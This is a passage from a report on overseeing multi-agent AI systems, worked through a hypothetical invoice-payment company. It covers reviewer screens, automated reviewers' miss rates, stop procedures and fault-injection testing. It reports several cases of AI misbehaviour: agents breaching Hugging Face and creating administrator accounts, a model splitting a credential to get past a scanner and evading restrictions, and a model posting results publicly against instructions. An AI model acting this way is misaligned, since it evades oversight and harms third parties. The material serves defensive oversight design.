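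Neither option was wrong, so the trial shows deference but not missed errors. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller and less certain. Five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, described in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, tested errors more directly. The 3,132 participants answered hard questions while seeing deliberately wrong AI suggestions, and could always say that they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones helped only slightly, so a bonus for vigilance probably wouldn't help the finance officer much.

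Fatigue is a loss of attention over many requests. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, although the people who reached 50 requests may also have worked differently from the others. Fatigue can lead people to disable review altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

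Even a sceptical, alert reviewer can miss errors when they lack context. They can't spot a changed account number that isn't on the screen, or recognise that the auditor's report file is harmful without seeing the earlier steps that made it so.

The pattern of missed errors can help the company tell the causes apart. If the officer catches more errors at 9 a.m. than at 4 p.m., fatigue is a likely cause. Automation bias is a likely cause if the officer catches more errors when the software hides the agent's recommendation. Errors that every reviewer misses at any hour suggest that the screen lacks information they need.

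### What the reviewer should see

For the payment to Northgate Paper, the officer's screen could contain six things:

| On the screen | Contents | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $1,900 to the account ending 3382 | A summary that leaves out the new account |
| Original request | The officer's own instruction, word for word | A lost hold on the firm in dispute |
| Chain of handoffs | Which agent supplied or changed each detail | An account number that came only from the invoice |
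| Evidence | The invoice beside this morning's copy of the supplier record | A mismatch between the two |
| Doubt | Nobody has confirmed who owns the account | A guess that a later agent treated as a fact |
| Consequences | The bank can't recall the payment; holding it may cost $15 | A rushed approval to avoid a small fee |

The screen should put the changed account at the top, because an officer with five minutes won't find it in a long log. It can show the chain of handoffs as one line per agent, with links to the full messages.

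Some experimental evidence supports showing the reviewer the original request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company tried giving the automated reviewer different parts of the record while designing auto mode. A version that was given only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because it could not distinguish them from dangerous ones without the request.

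Anthropic also hid the agent's explanations from the reviewer, because an agent could talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. The reviewer did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when the company restored the explanations and the results of the agent's tools. The same precaution seems worth trying with people, though they differ from classifiers, because some analysts repeated an agent's arguments as their own. This supports the earlier idea of asking for the officer's judgement before showing the agent's recommendation.

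### Time, authority and workload

A good screen is useless if the officer can't act on what it shows. The officer has to be able to hold a payment without proving that it is fraudulent. The company makes approving easier than holding if every hold requires a written explanation to the purchasing manager and an approval takes one click.

Waiting agents also put pressure on reviewers to work faster. According to Inc. Russia's report on Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond, and even a non-technical employee would need an estimated half of the working day to read everything their agents produce. If a company judges reviewers by the length of their queue, the queue will get shorter, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors.

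The limit on a reviewer's workload should depend on when another check would cost more than it is expected to save. Suppose an officer reviewing payments catches 80% of errors in the first 50 checks of the day and 40% after that. Each payment has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the expected loss is $10 per payment, so an early check saves $8 on average and a late one saves $4. Since each check costs $5, the officer should stop at 50. The average catch rate for the day would not show where to stop.

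The officer should also see the riskiest requests first, since the order of arrival is unrelated to importance. When the queue is longer than the limit, the remaining payments should go to the deputy or wait until the next day, because spending less time on each one would defeat the purpose of the review.

### How an automated reviewer screens actions

An automated reviewer can skip low-risk actions. In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, without sending them to the reviewer. It also allows edits inside the user's project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them. The reviewer checks everything else that the user's rules don't already permit, including shell commands, actions outside the folder and the creation of sub-agents.

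The reviewer is itself a language model. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it rereads the same record and reasons through the decision before confirming or lifting the block. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one runs only occasionally.

The reviewer doesn't see what the agent has read, so instructions planted in a document can't influence the reviewer directly. A separate program scans incoming documents for such instructions and warns the agent. But without seeing what the agent read, the reviewer can't always trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job on a server, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

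This is a serious gap for the invoice company. Like the permission gateway, the reviewer can't tell a payment to a fraudster from any other payment unless ordinary software checks the account against the company's records and gives the reviewer the result.

Sub-agents need extra checks. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to tidy some records, and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to delete the old ones. A reviewer that sees only the sub-agent's work would mistake the orchestrator's instruction for the user's and treat the deletion as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the delegation first, while the reviewer can still see that the user never mentioned deleting anything, and can refuse it. It then checks each of the sub-agent's actions. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer reads the full history of its actions in case it began following planted instructions partway through. At this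 stage the reviewer can only attach a warning for the orchestrator, so it cannot stop a payment that the sub-agent has already made.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Anthropic's software returns the reason to the agent and tells it to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision passes to the user. If no user is available, the software ends the session. The August article adds that the agent may ask for permission sooner, and that the reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

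Waiting for three blocks in a row before alerting the officer would be a poor rule for payments, because an agent whose first attempt is blocked might find a second route that the reviewer wrongly allows. The invoice company could let agents retry a blocked lookup, but it should send a blocked payment to the officer the first time.

### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's quick check alone and for both checks together:

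| Test | Quick check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions it blocked, from 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions it missed, from 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data it missed, from 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false alarms from 85 per 1,000 safe actions to 4, but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. A company that can afford more human review might prefer to have a person look at every action the quick check blocks.

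The 52 real actions, in which an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, are the most realistic part of the test and also the smallest. The reviewer missed about nine of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns of misses when the user's intent is unclear or the reviewer has too little information about the user's systems. An independent test published in April 2026, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic's test did.

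Later outside tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models to plant instructions that would cause real harm, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Anthropic commissioned that test, and it provides little evidence about the reviewer, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts even with permission checks turned off.

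Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement over having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tiers of reviewers in healthcare

An automated reviewer can also pass difficult cases to other automated reviewers before anyone calls a person. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models such a system on a hospital, with nurse, physician and specialist agents spread over three tiers. Each agent reports how risky the case is, how confident it is in that rating, its reasons, and whether to escalate. Any one agent can propose escalation. Agents in the next tier can accept the case or return it with comments. Returning cases saves work but also lets agents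 dismiss a correct warning. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

The system beat the next-best method on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it scored 62.0% on a test of medical triage (deciding who gets treatment first), compared with 57.1% for the best alternative.

Removing agents from the first tier reduced safety more than removing those of either higher tier, and putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. These results count against saving money by having a cheap model screen everything and keeping the expensive one for hard cases, because the cheap model won't escalate a hard case it doesn't recognise.

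Requests for human review often came from agents with more than 90% confidence, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. The system was therefore escalating cases because of possible harm as well as uncertainty, as the invoice company's rules do for large payments.

In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, a bigger gain than any the tiers produced, but two in five cases were still wrong. The triage test measured whether the chosen action matched a specified ethical attribute, so neither figure shows that patients would do better. Kim, Jeong and colleagues do show that a person with relevant knowledge can add something that more layers of agents don't.

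### Which improvement pays at the invoice company

At the chain's 97.0% reliability, an average payment carries an expected loss of $5.94, so a $5 review saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 5/5.94, or about 84%, of the errors. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would prevent $808 in losses a day by checking all 1,000 payments, but the reviews would cost $5,000.

The company could improve the review, send fewer payments to it, or put an automated reviewer in front. To compare these, suppose that:

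- the officer's catch rate is 60% with the present screen and 90% with a better one
- the company can pick out 75 payments that contain half of the day's errors
- an automated reviewer costs two cents per payment, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct payments
- the officer releases every correct payment, and every error costs the average $200.

The table shows the daily saving after the cost of review.

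| Approach | Payments the officer checks | 60% catch rate | 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | −$1,436 | $346 |
| Check the 75 riskiest | 75 | $1,407 | $2,298 |
| Automated reviewer, then the officer | 53 | $2,567 | $3,993 |

Better review alone barely breaks even. If the improved check took six minutes instead of five, it would cost $6, which is more than the expected loss on an average payment. Choosing which payments to review matters much more. Among the 75 riskiest, one in five is wrong, so a review is worth its cost if the officer catches more than 12.5% of the errors.

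The automated reviewer does best here because it finds more of the errors with fewer false alarms. That result assumes it catches 80% of errors, which is an invented figure. If it caught less than about 47%, the company would do better with its list of 75. Anthropic's figures don't show which is more likely, since they come from coding, and a reviewer built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agents.

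Adding a person after the automated reviewer can also make things worse. If the officer can release payments the reviewer has blocked, an error is stopped only when both catch it. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the officer catches 60% of those, they stop 48% of errors. If the company instead rejected every payment the reviewer flagged, at the earlier cost of $50 for each correct payment refused, it would save $3,277 a day, compared with $2,567 with the 60% officer. Asking the officer is worthwhile only if they catch at least about 75% of the flagged errors.

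The company should therefore improve the officer's screen even if the officer sees only 53 payments. It should also hide known errors among those payments to measure the share of errors the officer catches. Payments to changed bank accounts should still go straight to the officer, whatever the automated reviewer decides, because the officer can phone the supplier, while the automated reviewer can only read what the agents and the company's software give it.

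## Pausing, stopping and undoing work across the network

The officer can hold a single payment at an approval gate, but if the payment agent has started sending every payment to the wrong account, the company has to stop the work itself. That is harder in a network than with a single program, because the work is spread across different agents, the company's own systems and the bank.

### What keeps running after the orchestrator stops

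Suppose the officer shuts down the orchestrator at 10:42. The payment agent is a separate process with its own list of 400 invoices, so it can keep paying them. Payments it has already scheduled are queued at the bank and will go out unless someone cancels them. The agent's token for the bank's system also stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, and any program with a copy could use it until then.

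Reid and colleagues call sub-agents in this position "orphaned instances". The officer could easily miss them, because the orchestrator's status page would correctly show that it had stopped.

Withdrawing a permission can fail in a similar way if an agent checks its authority only at the start of a task, as the procurement agent with the $20,000 limit does. Reid and colleagues therefore want a revocation to interrupt agents in the middle of a task. The invoice company's gateway has much the same effect because it checks every action, but it can't undo an action it has already let through.

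### A full stop, step by step

The company should write the stop procedure in advance and have software outside the agents carry it out:

1. **Block new delegations.** Otherwise the orchestrator may treat a stopped agent as a failed one and start a replacement.
2. **Revoke permissions.** The gateway refuses every action except writing to the log, which the agents need for saving their progress. The company also asks the bank to cancel the payment agent's token. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will otherwise keep accepting it.
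3. **Signal every sub-agent.** Each agent receives an instruction to stop and passes it to any agents it has created.
4. **Hold queued actions.** Software freezes scheduled payments, unsent emails and pending database changes. It shouldn't delete them, because some are correct and the rest are evidence.
5. **Confirm that each process has ended.** A reply of "stopped" isn't proof. The software should check that the process is gone and that the gateway has received no more requests from it.
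6. **Record the unfinished work.** For every invoice, the record shows whether the payment is not started, ready to send, sent but unconfirmed, or complete.

If the company revokes permissions before sending the signal, an agent that misses the signal can't do much. Software can carry out the first four steps within seconds, but their order can change. For example, if a payment file is due to leave in two minutes, the company should hold it first.

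Reid and colleagues recommend "recursive shutdown", in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to shut down too. An orchestrator that has crashed can't send that signal, and one that is following a fraudster's instructions might not. The gateway should therefore keep its own list of agents, add to it whenever it authorises a delegation, and send the signals itself.

The invoices marked "sent but unconfirmed" need the most care. Someone has to check each one with the bank before any agent tries to pay it again.

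### When the signal doesn't arrive

A stop signal can fail because of a network fault or because an agent is missing from the list. Expiry times limit the damage without needing a signal. The payment agent's delegation record expires at 1 p.m., 2 hours 18 minutes after the attempted stop. At 125 payments an hour, the agent could still make almost 290 payments before then.

A shorter expiry time would help. The gateway could give the agent 15 minutes of authority at a time and renew it only while the work is supposed to continue. If the gateway stopped renewing, the agent could make at most 31 more payments. However, a fault in the renewal software would stop healthy agents too. Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting how long an agent's process can run, so that an orphan eventually shuts itself down.

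A cap on the number of agents addresses a different failure, in which agents keep creating more agents. If every agent created one more every five minutes, a single agent would become 64 in half an hour. With a cap of ten, the growth would end within 20 minutes. Reid and colleagues propose similar limits on computing resources and on how often agents call other services. All of these limits have to apply to the network as a whole, because if each agent had its own limit, the total allowed would grow with the number of agents.

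### How much to pause

The company can pause one action, one agent, one branch (an agent and all the agents below it in the delegation chain) or the whole network.

| Pause | What stops | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The payment for invoice 4471 | One invoice looks wrong | Other invoices have the same fault |
| One agent | All payments, while reading and matching continue | The payment agent is making mistakes | The orchestrator starts a replacement |
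| One branch | The matching agent and any search agents it created | Supplier details are coming from a bad source | Other agents have already used those details |
| Whole network | All the agents' work | Nobody knows where the fault is | Correct payments are late, and some work stops halfway |

A narrow pause is best when the company knows the cause. When it doesn't, it should pause the whole network and then restart the parts it finds to be sound. Stopping everything for 20 minutes delays about 42 invoices, most of which the agents can still pay the same day. If every payment is wrong, letting the fault continue costs about $417 a minute. The choice would be harder if waiting were dangerous, for example if the agents managed an electricity grid.

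### The exposure sum

The company can estimate what a fault would cost before anyone stops it:

exposure = wrong payments per hour × hours to notice and stop × average loss

Suppose a fault makes an agent get every payment wrong, and each payment goes to the bank immediately. The company takes two hours to notice and ten minutes to stop the work. At 125 payments an hour, about 271 payments go wrong, and at $200 each they cost about $54,000.

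| Change | Wrong payments sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | $54,000 |
| Stop in 5 minutes, not 10 | 260 | $52,000 |
| Notice in 1 hour, not 2 | 146 | $29,000 |
| Hold each payment for 30 minutes before it leaves | 208 | $42,000 |
| Allow at most 50 unconfirmed payments | 50 | $10,000 |

Halving the time to notice a fault saves $25,000, while halving the time to stop saves about $2,000. A cap on unconfirmed payments does better than either because it works even if nobody notices the fault. After each payment, separate software compares the account with the morning's copy of the supplier records. The payment counts as unconfirmed until it passes this check, and when 50 payments are unconfirmed, the gateway refuses the next one.

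The cap slows normal work if confirmation takes longer than 24 minutes, which is how long the agent takes to make 50 payments at 125 an hour. A ten-minute check would leave about 21 payments waiting, well below the cap. A one-hour check would cut output to 50 payments an hour, or 400 a day.

The company also has to decide what counts as confirmation. If "confirmed" means only that the bank accepted the payment, payments to fraudsters will pass and the cap won't limit them. The $10,000 figure uses the average loss, so 50 large payments to new suppliers, at $1,640 each, could cost $82,000. The company should therefore cap the total value of unconfirmed payments as well as their number.

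Muruaga's design for limiting agents caps irreversible effects, delegation depth and computing cost. The invoice company would need to adapt the cap on irreversible effects, because a fixed cap of 50 would end the day's work after 50 payments. The company needs a count that falls as payments pass the check.

### How long noticing can take

OpenAI's agents breached parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

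The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about earlier activity. On-call staff advise that OpenAI doesn't need to stop the test run. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline. |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the breach begins. |
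| 11–13 July | The agents breach Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | Another alert starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and begins containment. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model. |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice the activity and another four to report a complete shutdown, but the shutdown was incomplete. A faster shutdown after the alert would not have protected Hugging Face, because the breach had ended six days earlier.

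Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The June alert reached people who could trace it to a test run, so the failure was in deciding how to respond. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team had seen related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand its significance.

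These warnings are easier to interpret in hindsight, and suspicious network activity is less surprising during a test of hacking ability than in a payment system. But the restart on 7 July offers a useful lesson for any company. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it found, but new unauthorised activity began a day later through another one. Before restarting, the invoice company should check both that it has repaired the fault and that it has explained everything the agents did.

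Responders also had to do more than end the agents' processes. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Software can pause the work without waiting for a person to notice a problem. At the invoice company, it might do so when several payments in a row fail the account check, when bank details suddenly start changing more often, or when an agent keeps retrying a blocked action.

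Suppose the software checks for such signs every 15 minutes, or 32 times a day, and 1% of checks raise a false alarm. That makes 80 false alarms in a year of 250 working days. If each takes half an hour of the officer's time and causes two $15 late fees, each costs $60 and all 80 cost $4,800.

In the exposure example, the trigger would cut the time to notice from two hours to 15 minutes and save $43,750. It would pay for itself if the company expected such a fault at least once every nine years. With the cap in place, it would save nothing, because 52 payments would go out in the 15 minutes needed to notice the fault and the ten needed to stop it, and the cap would already have stopped them at 50. The trigger would matter more for a fault that the confirmation check can't detect.

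The greater harm from false alarms may be that people stop taking alarms seriously. If one real fault occurs each year among 80 false alarms, an officer who dismisses every alarm will be right almost 99% of the time. Software that pauses the work first and requires a person to restart it is safer than software that keeps working until someone decides the alarm is real.

The response can also become stronger as evidence accumulates. For platforms shared by several organisations, Reid and colleagues describe tiered circuit breakers that first limit the rate of activity and later pause the whole system. They advise keeping the trigger conditions secret from participants so that their agents can't game them.

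### Pausing and restoring a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused and then gradually restored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after limited use by some staff revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, including attempts to get around restrictions.

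OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions was not enough, and that it also had to consider what outcome a sequence of actions was leading towards. In one case, a scanner blocked a model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and rejoined them later.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and made its sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm.

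OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no numbers. It rated all the actions they missed as low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out before running. An outside assessor might have rated that one as more severe.

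By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A remaining weakness is that the user who decides whether to resume usually wants the task finished. For payments, the invoice company could require someone other than the requester to restart the work.

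A monitor also protects only the sessions it is connected to. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran in test settings without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later ran that review on records from some of the agents and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions.

### Stopping halfway through linked actions

Some actions are safe only if they are all completed. For example, a payment agent might submit a payment, save the bank's receipt and mark the invoice as paid. If the company stops the agent after the first step, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next agent may pay it again.

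One solution is to let the agent finish the set it has started but not begin another. If a set takes about a minute, roughly two payments will be in progress at any time. If the payment agent is faulty, finishing them could lose the company $400. Stopping immediately would leave the two payments in doubt, and checking them at the bank would cost $10. The company should therefore stop the payment agent at once if it is faulty, but let it finish if the fault is elsewhere and the payments in progress have passed their checks.

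The agent can make an immediate stop safer by writing "about to pay invoice 4471" in the log before it submits the payment. Whoever restarts the work then has a short list of payments to check. Giving every payment a unique reference also helps, provided the bank refuses a second payment with the same reference.

### Checkpoints, cancellation windows and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents' state, such as their notes, memories and remaining work. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that a company can return the agents to a known good state. Restoring a checkpoint can remove a false supplier record from the matching agent's memory, but it doesn't change anything at the bank.

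Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make things worse. If the company restores the payment agent at 11:00 to its state at 10:00, the agent loses its record of the 125 payments it made in between and may make them all again. Software has to compare the agent's restored payment record with the bank's records before the agent restarts.

The checkpoint also has to be older than the fault. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour and takes two hours to notice a fault, the latest checkpoint will already contain it. The company should keep several days of checkpoints, because some faults take much longer to find.

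The 30-minute hold in the exposure table is a cancellation window, but it allows only about 63 of the 271 payments to be cancelled, because the others go out before anyone notices the fault. Catching them all would take a window longer than the 2 hours 10 minutes needed to notice the fault and stop the payments. Collecting small payments in one file for release at four o'clock gives most of them a window that long, though an invoice processed at half past three gets only 30 minutes.

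Once an action has taken effect, the company can only try to offset it with a compensating action, such as asking for a refund, sending a correction or accepting a credit against the next invoice.

The order of compensating actions matters. After a payment to a false account, the company should contact the bank first, because the chance of recovering the money falls quickly. It should then restore the supplier's old account number before reopening the invoice, or the next payment will go to the same false account. Checking 271 wrong payments at five minutes each would take a person almost 23 hours. The cap would reduce the number to 50, which would take just over four hours.

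Some actions cannot be usefully undone by a later action. OpenAI's long-running model submitted its results to a public benchmark, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's internal Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

### When other organisations' agents are involved

Suppose the invoice company also has a purchasing agent, which orders $8,000 of paper at 10:30. A minute later, the supplier's agent reserves the stock and books a lorry. When the officer stops the network at 10:42, the purchasing agent can't order anything else, but the lorry is still booked.

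The company can always stop its own agents, revoke the credentials it issued, hold its own queue and refuse incoming messages. It can't end the supplier's process, delete data the supplier has received or cancel the order on its own authority. Reid and colleagues point out that for these actions it has to rely on cooperation, the contract's dispute process or the courts.

If the supplier's agent gets no reply, it might resend its questions, assume that the order stands or sell the stock to someone else. The company's stop procedure should therefore send each business partner a message saying which agents have stopped, when their authority ended and whom to contact. The message serves as a request and a record, but the partner may not read it until the next morning.

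Shared rules can give the company more control if the members agree on them beforehand. A trading platform can delay transactions, suspend an agent or pause all trading. Reid and colleagues also recommend a joint plan for responding to data leaks and a requirement that members report incidents to each other. But a platform can enforce its rules only on its own system. AI Village eventually banned o3, the model that had invented a mailing list, but the ban did not apply anywhere else.

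In open environments without shared rules, the last reliable place to stop is just before the company makes a commitment. Reid and colleagues suggest that, on shared platforms, both agents first send a structured statement of the terms they are accepting. The invoice company could apply the same rule to its own agents elsewhere and have its gateway check the terms and the purchasing agent's current authority before releasing the order.

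## Testing whether the safeguards work

The invoice company now has approval gates, escalation thresholds, a gateway and a stop procedure, but the figures for how well they work, such as the officer's 90% catch rate, are assumptions. The company can replace these assumptions with measurements by putting errors and faults into the network and recording how the agents and people respond.

### Why the whole network needs testing

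Testing each agent separately would miss a failure like the lost hold on the firm in dispute. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the agents as they will run in deployment and letting them interact over many rounds, since some failures take time to develop. In their 2025 guide, they add that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. The test copy therefore needs the same prompts, tools and permissions as the live network.

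A test of the safeguards also needs to include the same people who work with the agents in actual use. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, caught and fixed each error when a person and several agents ran experiments together. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved two or more participants. The person rarely fixed errors, but often caught about as many of the other participants' errors as the lead agent did.

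*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that no test programme can cover every path an agent might take. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so a fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs. The company should start by testing for the failures that would do the most damage, and repeat each test.

### Faults at handoffs

Test software placed between two agents can interfere with their messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, programming and office work. The researchers dropped, delayed or corrupted messages, replaced them with old ones, or removed part of their contents. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed, though some of those would have failed anyway.

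About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent: the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. When a fault removed part of a message, 76.2% of the failures were silent. In one run, three required pieces of evidence were missing and the checking agent accepted the message. The final answer was still right, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence hadn't arrived. This strict standard raises their failure rates, but it suits payments, where an unchecked account number can be right by luck.

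The invoice company could test the software by deleting the "Not verified" row from the handoff for invoice 4471. The software passes if it rejects the handoff, and fails if the payment goes ahead, even to the right account.

The network's layout greatly affected the success rate. In one layout, evidence passed along a single chain of agents, and in another, a supervisor received it. A third added a direct route from the working agent to the agent making the final decision. When faults occurred, the third layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor. Almost all of this advantage came from faults in the last handoff, where the copy of the evidence sent by the direct route survived. Changing to this layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

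The company's morning copy of the supplier records is a second route for recovering evidence. The tester should also corrupt both copies at once, because Zhou and colleagues found that recovery fails when the same fault affects every route.

A short delay to one message can slow the whole run by much more. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), researchers delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a network of programming agents. The average slowdown was 59 times the delay, but the median was 6.6 times, so a few runs produced most of the average. Some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation between runs. The company should check whether one slow message makes the orchestrator stop waiting for the payment agent and start a second one.

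### Gates, revoked permissions and unanswered requests

These controls have one right result, so a single failure is enough to fail the test.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval request to its lasting effect. The tester checks that the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, that a rejection blocks every route to the action, and that a changed action needs new approval. The writer's own approval queue, meant to keep certain decisions with people, failed this audit. At the invoice company, the tester should reject a payment and then check the bank's records, because the gateway's log won't show a payment that bypassed it.

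To test revocation, the company can start a batch of small payments to an account it owns and withdraw the payment agent's permission halfway through. No more payments should go out after that. The tester should then try the agent's old token directly with the bank, since the gateway could be blocking payments even though the token is still valid.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators inside AI companies should check whether warnings reach a suitable reviewer soon enough to prevent harm. The invoice company can test this by asking the officer and the deputy to leave one request unanswered. The payment should stay on hold, the deputy should receive the request on time, and the agents should keep processing the other invoices without opening a second request.

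A harder version of the test sends too many requests at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 warnings for a team that reviews about 50 records a week, a backlog of almost two years. If a fault flagged 300 payments at the invoice company, the officer would need more than three full days to check them. The test shows whether the company slows the agents down or the officer checks each payment faster.

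### Stop drills

A stop drill should include deliberate failures. In a test copy of the network, the tester can leave one sub-agent off the gateway's list and make another ignore the stop signal. The tester then follows the shutdown procedure, notes the time of the last action and compares the list of unfinished invoices with the test bank's records. Restoring a checkpoint afterwards shows whether the agents try to pay any invoice twice.

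Once the network passes, the company can hold unannounced drills, including one when the officer is away. Reid and colleagues give no trial results for their advice on shutdown and revocation, so the company's own drills may be its only evidence of whether these measures work.

### Reconstructing what happened

After a real failure, someone has to work out from the records where it began. Reid and colleagues suggest practising on completed work. Reviewers explain what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in. The company measures how accurate the account is, how long it took, which handoffs the reviewers missed and how confident they were. If the tester has planted a fault at a known handoff, the company can compare the reviewers' account with the correct answer.

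Reviewers' confidence should not count towards whether a safeguard passes its test. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. The employees used either the agent's ordinary record of steps or a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

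Participants were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the new screen, which is no meaningful difference in such a small study. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen. But clearer records can make mistaken reviewers more certain. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

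### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct actions that a reviewer or the software stops |
| Share escalated | Share of all wrong actions that reach a person |
| Time to notice | From the first wrong action until a person recognises the problem |
| Time to stop | From then until the last related action |
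| Recovery | Share of the loss recovered, and the time until the records are right |
| Reviewer workload | Checks per day, time per check and age of the oldest request |

A reviewer's catch rate counts only the errors that reach the reviewer. Suppose the tester puts 100 known errors into the incoming invoices. The automated reviewer sends 80 to the officer, who stops 72 of them. The officer's catch rate is 90%, but 28 of the 100 errors still result in wrong payments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring this end-to-end miss rate by spreading deliberate errors across all the agents' activity.

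A reviewer can block every unauthorised action by rejecting everything, including necessary actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore separately reports the share of unauthorised actions blocked and the share of necessary actions completed. It also reports the number of permission requests and the time people spend on them.

Timing each stage separately shows where the delay is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites OpenAI's account of an incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. At the invoice company's rate, about 350 payments would have gone out by then, most of them after the review began.

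Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 invoices a day, the difference would be 96 reviews, or $480, per day.

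### Reading a low override rate

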